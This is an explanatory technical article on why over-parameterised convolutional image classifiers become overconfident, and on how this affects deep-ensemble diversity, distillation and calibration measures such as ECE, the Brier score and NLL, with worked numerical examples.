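# Overconfidence in over-parameterised convolutional networks and its effect on ensemble diversity and calibration

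## What confidence, ensembles and distillation are

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. The highest probability is its confidence. A convolutional neural network computes these probabilities with a stack of layers that slide small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across the image. On new images, large networks of this kind tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their confidence implies. Averaging the predictions of a group of networks, called an ensemble, usually helps. But running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train a single network that needs less computation to imitate it, which is called distillation. An ensemble is only worth the extra computation if its members' predictions differ, and large networks' predictions hardly differ on the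 images they were trained on.

### From an image to a probability

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of networks, describes a small version that takes a 32×32-pixel colour image as input. The first layer applies 16 filters, each three pixels by three, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at every point. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers. The maps shrink from 32×32 to 16×16 to 8×8, while the number of filters grows from 16 to 32 to 64. The network then averages each of the 64 final maps to a single number, and a last layer forms ten weighted sums of those numbers, one for each class.

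These ten sums are the logits, the raw class scores. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.982. A network can therefore become more confident by producing larger logits, without changing its answers.

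Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers in its filters and its last layer) in small steps, each of which lowers a loss on a batch of labelled images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class, averaged over the images. This loss is large when the network is confident and wrong. In the example above, it is 0.14 if the first class is the true one and 4.1 if the third is.

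Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average over the true distribution of labels is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If seven in ten blurry pictures of some kind show cats and the rest show dogs, the best output is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. But training averages the loss over a finite set of images, each normally with one label, and on that set the loss is lowest when the network gives every recorded label a probability of 1.

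It matters which images a figure comes from, because each set has a different use. Training images are used to set the network's parameters. Validation images are kept out of training and used to choose settings such as the learning rate, and later to fit corrections to confidence. Test images are used only for the final score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) divided the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, which is still a common split.

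### Over-parameterised networks

A network is over-parameterised when it has enough capacity to fit every label in its training set, even labels that make no sense. In practice, such networks have many more parameters than there are training images.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) established this for convolutional networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained standard networks without retuning them. A small version of the Inception convolutional network, with about 1.65 million parameters, learned 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test images.

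Neither of those runs used regularisation, which means measures that limit memorising. With random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), test accuracy with true labels rose to 89.05%. Training accuracy was 100% in every case, so it doesn't show whether a network has learned what frogs look like or has only memorised meaningless labels.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks fitted their training sets when random noise replaced the pictures. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with that fraction. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Regularisation did not reliably prevent such fitting, although AlexNet, an older convolutional design, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when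 weight decay was on.

They also proved that a network with only two layers and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 3,072 numbers per image, this is 103,072 weights. The construction projects the examples onto a line on which no two coincide, then gives each example a hidden unit that switches on just before that example's position. Each example therefore activates one unit that no earlier example on the line activates, and that unit's weight can be set to produce the output the example needs. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that ordinary training finds them comes from the random-label runs.

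*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it is still puzzling that these networks work at all on new images. If they were effectively a simple class of models, classical theory would predict similar training and test error, so training on random labels should visibly fail. It doesn't, so the networks are not simple even in this effective sense, yet they generalise well on natural data. For confidence, the relevant point is that a perfect training score is normal for these networks and gives almost no information about how they behave on other data.

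### The standard test beds

Most of the experiments on overconfidence and ensemble diversity use a few small data sets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of vehicles and animals, with 5,000 training images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same format and total size but 100 classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), which leaves only 500 training images per class and makes it much harder. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the splits that Nam, Yoon and colleagues used in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021). The official test labels of TinyImageNet are not public, so they tested on its official validation images and held back some of the training images for validation.

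| Data set | Image size | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The networks are mostly ResNets and their wider variants. In a ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. ResNet-32 has 0.46 million parameters and a test error of 7.51% on CIFAR-10; ResNet-110 has 1.7 million and 6.43% in its best run. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) kept the blocks but multiplied the number of filters. Their WRN-28-10, often written WideResNet-28x10, has 28 convolutional layers at ten times the original width. It has 36.5 million parameters, about 730 per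 CIFAR training image, and test errors of 4.17% on CIFAR-10 and 20.50% on CIFAR-100.

Adding parameters does not by itself make test accuracy worse. The ResNet paper also tested a network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters. Its training error fell below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 110-layer network's, and the paper attributes this to overfitting. WRN-28-10 has nearly twice as many parameters as the 1,202-layer network and makes about half as many errors.

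### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of one design, each trained from a different random start. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, every member trains on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order, and the ensemble's output is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5 as a default. Their method also has an optional step, training on slightly perturbed images, which is not part of what people now usually mean by "deep ensemble". Older ensemble methods made the members differ by training each one on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the random start and the shuffling made neural networks differ enough, and that resampling made their results worse, plausibly because a standard resample contains only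 about 63% of the distinct examples.

Averaging changes the prediction only where ensemble members disagree. Suppose one member gives an image a probability of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and another gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each, which is reasonable given their disagreement, even though each member was very confident. If both members give 0.95 for cat, the average is also 0.95, so the second network doesn't change the prediction.

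*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of ways to estimate how unsure a network should be, still rates deep ensembles the gold standard for quality, but places them among the most computationally demanding methods. At inference, when the system is in use, an ensemble of M networks needs all M in memory and M runs for each image. An ensemble of four WideResNet-28x10 networks, for example, has 146 million parameters.

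### Distillation

Distillation moves that extra computation back into training. A model that takes less computation to run, called the student, learns to match a model or ensemble, called the teacher, on a set of images called the transfer set. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already compressed ensembles into single models before *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form.

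Hinton and colleagues start from the idea that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than its answer. A teacher might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. The ratio between the two reflects how the teacher generalises, which is information a label doesn't contain. But a confident teacher makes these probabilities so small that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a number τ, the distillation temperature, before the softmax. With τ = 4, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

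The student trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a match to these softened targets. If z stands for the student's logits, v for the teacher's and y for the true label, then

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, softmax(z)) + α · τ² · CE(softmax(v/τ), softmax(z/τ))

where CE(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ is the cross-entropy between a target a and an output b, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. Many papers write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The two differ by an amount that does not depend on the student, so training comes out the same.

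The factor τ² lets an experimenter change the temperature without also changing the balance between label and teacher. Without this factor, the gradient of the matching term with respect to a student logit is 1/τ times the gap between the two softened probabilities. At high temperature that gap also shrinks roughly as 1/τ, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/τ², which the factor cancels. In the high-temperature limit, if the logits are centred on zero for each image, minimising the matching term is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's. At lower temperatures, very negative logits count for little, which may help because the teacher's training hardly constrained them.

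Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight on the true labels. Nam and colleagues used α = 0.9 throughout, with τ = 4 on CIFAR-10 and τ = 1 on CIFAR-100, where τ = 4 worked badly.

Early results with distillation were strong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained normally and 74 when trained to match a larger network that made 67. In speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues averaged ten networks and raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student the same size as one member reached 60.8%, more than 80% of the gain. An important difference from image classification is that each speech network had about 85 million parameters and some 700 million training examples, so it can hardly have memorised them. The ten members therefore probably still disagreed on much of the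 data that the student learned from.

### Two temperatures

The word "temperature" has a second use in this field, which is easy to confuse with the first because both temperatures divide logits. Guo and colleagues correct an overconfident network after training by dividing its logits by a single number T, the calibration temperature, which they choose to minimise NLL on the validation images. This changes the network's confidence but never its predicted class. They note that distillation also divides logits by a temperature.

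The distillation temperature τ is used only while the student is being trained. The experimenter chooses it in advance or by trial and applies it to both teacher and student, but the finished student runs at a temperature of 1. The calibration temperature T is applied to one model after training and stays in place when that model is in use. A student distilled at τ = 4 may still be overconfident and need its own T. Hinton and colleagues write T for the distillation temperature, while Nam and colleagues write τ for it and τ* for the calibration temperature. Here τ always refers to distillation and T to calibration.

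### The problem

Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further by raising its confidence on those images. Its confidence on new images rises too, whether or not its accuracy does. Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy. If every member of an ensemble gives almost all its probability to the correct label of every training image, the members' outputs on those images are almost identical, as Nam and colleagues showed with eight ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10. A student network trained to copy the ensemble on the training images therefore gets nearly the same targets as it would from any single member, and learns little about the disagreements that make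 the ensemble useful on new images.

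## Measuring whether a network is overconfident

To measure overconfidence, an experimenter runs the network on labelled images it was not trained on, and records the network's confidence in each prediction and whether the predicted class was right. Training images are unsuitable because a network that has fitted them looks well calibrated on them.

Write Ŷ for the predicted class, P̂ for its confidence and Y for the true label. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

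P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

so that, for example, the network is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. No finite test set can check this directly, because confidence is a continuous quantity and few images share exactly the same value. The usual solution is to sort the images into bins of similar confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and to compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.

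A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues plot a histogram of confidences above it. The histogram is worth including because most of a modern network's predictions fall in the top one or two bins, so the most striking gap may come from a few images.

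### Expected and maximum calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With n images in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is a bin's accuracy and conf its average confidence. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap, maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images and its confidences fall into three groups:

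| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.028 + 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.063, and the MCE is 0.15. Over all 1,000 images, the mean confidence is 0.903 and the accuracy is 0.840, so the difference is also 0.063. The ECE equals this difference because every group is overconfident, so taking absolute values changes nothing.

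If the middle group had been right 95% of the time instead of 65%, its gap would still be 0.15 in size and the ECE would still be 0.063. But overall accuracy would be 0.900, and the network would be overconfident by only 0.003 on average. ECE therefore can't show by itself that a network is overconfident, and the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy should always be reported with it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.033 and 0.030 in the altered example.

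*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still describes ECE as the measure papers usually report, and suggests MCE for applications where a large error in one region would be dangerous. But MCE is fragile because it depends on a single bin. If a bin holds four images at confidence 0.5, a perfectly calibrated network has a one in eight chance of getting all four right or all four wrong, which would make the MCE at least 0.5.

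### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Binning can hide calibration errors. Putting all the images of the altered example into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.063 to 0.003, because the overconfident and underconfident groups cancel. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that this makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration or just more cancellation. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, a binned calibration error is never larger than the true one and can be zero for a miscalibrated model.

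Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a bad case for binning. Their model's probabilities are wrong by 0.2 everywhere, but they alternate between too high and too low over 25 cycles as the probability rises. The true mean squared error of the probabilities is 0.04, but ten bins can capture at most 0.016 of this. The error in real networks probably varies much more smoothly, so I expect the second bias to matter more for them in small samples.

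That second bias comes from chance, because each bin's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of images. The estimate will usually differ from the true accuracy even if the network is perfectly calibrated. ECE takes the absolute value of each error, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated network with the three confidence levels in the table would have an average ECE of about 0.011 on 1,000 images. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which makes the accuracy estimates noisier.

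Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure the bias in estimates of expected calibration error (ECE). They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten real networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then drew artificial predictions from the curves, so that they knew the true calibration error. One simulated model had the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and was perfectly calibrated by construction. With 200 images and 15 equal-width bins, its measured ECE was still systematically large. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to use ECE to show that a correction has worked.

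The simplest remedy Roelofs and colleagues propose is to use bins that hold equal numbers of images ("equal-mass" bins) instead of bins of equal width, which reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. They also recommend a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the contribution from chance, and their own method, ECE-sweep. ECE-sweep adds equal-mass bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, assuming that a reasonable network does not become less accurate as its confidence rises. When they used each measure to choose among three correction methods for the ten networks, standard ECE led to the best choice three times and ECE-sweep seven times.

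Chance error also differs between networks, so comparisons can mislead. A bin's accuracy is noisiest when the true accuracy is near 0.5, so less accurate networks get a larger upward bias. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives a severe example from a family of ResNets on ImageNet. After a correction for average overconfidence, their ECE had a nearly linear relationship with classification error, and the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated.

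### Measures without bins

Several measures avoid bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace them with kernel smoothing, where the estimate at each confidence level is an average over nearby predictions that gives closer ones more weight. Their procedure sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically and also produces a reliability diagram. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* instead recommends cumulative measures, which track the running total of the differences between outcomes and predicted probabilities as the predicted probability rises. It objects that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst fudge the result, deliberately or not.

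Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, sorts the predictions by probability and multiplies each prediction's error (outcome minus probability) by the next prediction's error. The average of these products estimates the squared calibration error. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If the model is overconfident in some range of probabilities, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products tend to be positive. The method is for yes/no outcomes, but it can be used on an image classifier if the outcome is whether the predicted class was right.

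Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that, for any estimator of the squared calibration error, there are distributions on which its average is wrong by a fixed amount, however large the sample. Any estimate therefore has to assume some smoothness. This assumption seems mild for ordinary networks, and the theorem is more a reason to check that two different estimators agree than to give up on measuring.

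### Intervals and tests

Chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated network an ECE above zero, so a nonzero ECE is not by itself evidence of miscalibration. Consistency sampling, which *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes and builds on, estimates the ECE values that a perfectly calibrated network would produce on a test set of the same size. The experimenter keeps the network's confidences but replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, marking each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, then computes the ECE and repeats the process a thousand times. In the worked example, the simulated ECEs would cluster around 0.011, and the network's ECE of 0.063 would be far outside their range.

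The same logic applies to single bins. If the 100 predictions at confidence 0.50 were calibrated, their accuracy would have a standard error of 0.05, so the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The gap in the 200 predictions at 0.80 is more than five standard errors, and the gap in the 700 at 0.99 is more than ten, although it looks smaller on the diagram. A band on the diagram can show how much variation to expect from chance. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) uses a 95% band.

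*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in the score. It redraws the test examples with replacement many times, recomputes the smooth ECE each time with a newly chosen smoothing width, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For ordinary ECE, the whole bootstrap interval may be too high, because redrawing the data does not remove the upward bias.

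Calibration tests can also mislead. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) found that several classical tests, including one variant of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, rejected correct models almost every time in the sparsest data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that with a large enough sample, a test will reject any real model, because none is exactly calibrated. The size of the calibration error is usually more informative than the test result.

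### The classes the network did not choose

ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. The other probabilities matter if a doctor wants to know how likely the second diagnosis is, or if a student network is trained on all of a teacher's probabilities. Nixon and colleagues therefore proposed classwise measures. For each class, their static calibration error (SCE) bins the probabilities that the network gives to that class across all images and compares them with how often the class was the true one. It then averages over classes. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) does the same with equal-mass bins.

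A correction tends to score best on the measure that most resembles it, so it can improve one of the two kinds of measure and worsen the other. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on validation data. On ImageNet this cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but a class-by-class version of ECE fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. When they fitted the correction separately for each class, the class-by-class error fell further, to 0.156, but ordinary ECE rose to 0.083, which is worse than with no correction.

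Even without corrections, the measures rank networks differently. When Nixon and colleagues used many variants of calibration error to rank ten networks of the same design, the average correlation between rankings (1 is perfect agreement) was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and mostly below 0.2 on MNIST. Ten similar networks probably differ little in true calibration, so some of this disagreement is noise, but the disagreement is still a good reason to distrust small differences in a published ranking.

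Classwise measures also have drawbacks. On CIFAR-100 they use a million probabilities from 10,000 test images, most of which are so close to zero that they dominate the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. A measure's name also doesn't always identify the calculation used. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), the widely used code for SCE pools the classes together, unlike the original definition.

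### Calibration and refinement

A perfectly calibrated network can still be useless. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image is right 10% of the time with a confidence of 10%, so its ECE and classwise calibration error are both zero. A less obvious case, which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists among the limitations of ECE, is a fairly accurate network that reports the same high confidence for every input. Such a network may be right as often as its confidence implies, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

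Proper scoring rules catch both cases. One is NLL, the usual training loss. Another is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where yᵢₖ is 1 if k is the true class of image i and 0 otherwise. The uninformative CIFAR-10 classifier gets an NLL of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90, both very poor. Some papers compute the Brier score only from the confidence and whether the prediction was right, which gives different numbers, so a report should state the version.

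Any proper score splits exactly into two parts. Berta and colleagues write the split, which Bröcker proved in 2009, as

average loss = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

Here f(X) is the network's output and C is the true distribution of labels among all inputs that get that output. The first term is the calibration loss, which measures how far f(X) is from C. The second is the refinement loss, which would remain even if we replaced every output with its C. It is low when the outputs separate easy cases from hard ones.

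When the Brier score is computed on whether the predicted class is right, a group with confidence c and accuracy a has an average loss of (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures calibration and the second refinement. If every prediction in the worked example is given its group's mean confidence, calibration contributes 0.006 and refinement 0.103, for a total of 0.109. A network with the same accuracy that reports 0.84 for every image has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.134. This network has the better ECE, but the one in the worked example is clearly more useful, because its confidence separates images it gets right 95% of the time from images it gets right 45% of the time.

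The two networks rank in the same order under NLL, at 0.379 and 0.440. However, the 700 predictions at 0.99 account for about 70% of the first network's calibration loss under NLL, compared with about a fifth under the Brier score, where most of the loss comes from the middle group. A wrong answer has an NLL of 4.6 at 0.99 and 3.0 at 0.95, while the squared errors are 0.98 and 0.90. Large networks make most of their predictions near the top of the scale, so NLL is more sensitive to their typical overconfidence. A few mislabelled test images can also distort NLL more, because the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

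The split also suggests estimating calibration error as the amount the loss would fall with the best possible correction of the outputs. Berta and colleagues fit a correction on part of the test data and measure how much it lowers the loss on the rest. An imperfect correction lowers the loss by less than the best one would, so on average the estimate is never too high. Their V-ECE extends this method from proper scores to the absolute gaps that ECE uses.

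The tests used classifiers of tabular data, with simulated labels so that the true calibration error was known. For two-class problems, most of the estimators fitted and scored on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13% to 34%. Even so, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy, so it seems good enough for measuring top-class confidence alone. For whole probability vectors, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of the five methods tested, but the ranking may not carry over unchanged to convolutional image classifiers.

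### What to report, and on how many images

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend evaluating uncertainty with several measures together. For overconfidence, a sensible minimum is accuracy, the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy, NLL, the Brier score, and ECE with equal-mass bins and the number of bins stated. The ECE should be reported with the value that a perfectly calibrated network would get by chance on the same test set, and the reliability diagram should be shown with its histogram. A classwise measure is also needed when the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one will be used, as in distillation.

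NLL and the Brier score both improve with accuracy, so a better score does not necessarily mean better calibration. Minderer and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicts each score from classification error, then compared how far each network fell above or below it.

The amount of data needed depends on the question. The signed gap is a plain average, with no bins and no upward bias. In the worked example, its 95% interval is 0.063 ± 0.020 with 1,000 images, and would narrow to about ± 0.006 with 10,000. A thousand images are therefore enough to detect average overconfidence of several percentage points.

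Detecting miscalibration without assuming its shape takes many test images. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 images to detect an error of 2% reliably, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10%. Fewer may be enough for real networks, because their confidences bunch near 1, where outcomes vary less, but CIFAR's 10,000 test images still give little support to claims about differences of a fraction of a percentage point. Claims about individual classes have even less support, because CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and TinyImageNet has 50. If a network is right on 80% of a class, 100 images determine that accuracy only to within about eight percentage points.

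## Finding out why a trained network is overconfident

A signed gap between confidence and accuracy shows that a network is overconfident, but not why. The best-supported explanation is that training keeps raising the network's confidence after it classifies every training image correctly.

### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters. Let the margin m be the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) if the prediction is right and ln(1 + eᵐ) if it is wrong. Now multiply every margin by a common factor s. Starting from s = 1, the average loss L changes at the rate

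dL/ds = average of m · (confidence − correct)

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

If the network is overconfident on average over its training images, with large-margin images weighted more heavily, training lowers the loss by shrinking the margins. If it is underconfident, training enlarges them. At some scale in between, confidence roughly matches accuracy on the training images. But once the network classifies every training image correctly, its accuracy is 1 and its confidence is always below 1. Larger margins then always lower the loss, and no finite scale minimises it. Training can enlarge the margins simply by scaling up the last layer's weights.

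Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) and worked out how fast the weights grow. They assume the data are separable, meaning some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly. At any finite weights, moving in the direction of w* lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient can't be zero. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient of a smooth loss to zero, which can happen here only if the weights grow to infinity.

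After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. The logarithm appears because the gradient shrinks like e⁻ᵐ as the margins grow. If the smallest margins are about log t, the gradient is about 1/t, which is also the rate at which log t increases. Ten times as many steps therefore add only about 2.3 to the smallest margins.

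ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Long training can therefore keep improving the boundary, and so the accuracy, while also inflating the confidence. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t. But if the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t, because the margin in favour of the wrong class grows at that rate.

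The theorem applies to a deep network only in restricted cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. For ordinary training of all the layers, the evidence is an experiment. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no regularisation and a constant learning rate, for far longer than is usual:

| Epoch (pass through the training set) | 50 | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |
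|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (norm) of the weights | 13.6 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 1.2% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 10.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, even though validation errors fell by more than a quarter. Most practical training runs stop much earlier and use weight decay, which makes a finite optimum possible. Their margins stay finite but can still become much larger than the accuracy on new images justifies.

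### A worked example

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training image correctly and 94% of test images, and that every image has the same margin m, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The test NLL is then

0.94 · ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.06 · ln(1 + eᵐ)

It is lowest where the confidence equals the accuracy, at m = ln(0.94/0.06) ≈ 2.75.

| Margin | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test accuracy |
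|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.373 | 94% |
| 2.75 | 0.940 | 0.062 | 0.227 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.258 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.480 | 94% |

The training loss keeps falling as the margin grows past 2.75. By the time the margin reaches 8, the test NLL has more than doubled to 0.480, and the network is almost certain of every answer, including the 6% that are wrong. Those wrong answers account for nearly all of the test NLL. Dividing every margin by 2.9 would bring the margin back to about 2.75 and reverse the increase in test NLL.

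From here on, the ECE levels off at the test error, 0.06, because confidence can't exceed 1. It is already within 0.001 of that at a margin of 8. The NLL, however, keeps rising by about 0.06 for each further unit of margin. A nearly flat ECE late in training therefore doesn't mean that the logits have stopped growing.

The example exaggerates the harm done by wrong answers, because real networks usually have smaller margins on the images they get wrong.

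### The same pattern in real training runs

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which randomly skips some of the network's blocks during training. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epoch 250, test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped immediately. For the rest of the run the NLL got worse, while the error improved from 29% to 27%. They describe this as overfitting that shows up in the probabilities and not in the classifications. Stopping this run at the lowest validation NLL would have produced a less accurate network.

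Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, looked at which test images cause the rise. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 150 and 250. Test NLL and ECE both rose markedly after epoch 150. The average NLL kept falling for correctly classified test images, so the whole rise in NLL came from the misclassified ones. The predicted distributions became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

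One weakness of comparing the two groups is that their membership changes. As the error falls, the network starts to classify the easier images in the misclassified group correctly, and they leave it. This would raise the group's average loss even if the loss on each remaining image stayed the same. It can't explain the rise in NLL over the whole test set, though, because that set always includes the same images.

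Mukhoti and colleagues also compared the size of the last layer's weights in networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and with focal loss, a variant that gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. The focal-loss networks had larger weights at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, around the time when the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. This fits the logit-growth explanation, although it is a correlation between two quantities that both change late in training. Early stopping did not solve the problem, because the cross-entropy network chosen for the lowest validation ECE was better calibrated on test images but made significantly more errors.

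### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

If overconfidence comes from fitting the training set too completely, changes that make fitting easier should increase overconfidence. Guo and colleagues tested four such changes on CIFAR-100, and all four increased it.

Guo and colleagues first varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, then the width of a ResNet with 14 layers. ECE rose substantially with both, although larger networks often made fewer errors. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) cite one of Guo and colleagues' results, for a wide ResNet whose average confidence on CIFAR-100 was 87% while its accuracy was 72%.

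The third change was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread for each batch of images, and makes deep networks much easier to train. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy improved slightly but calibration worsened, whatever learning rate they used. They say it is difficult to pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the final predictions.

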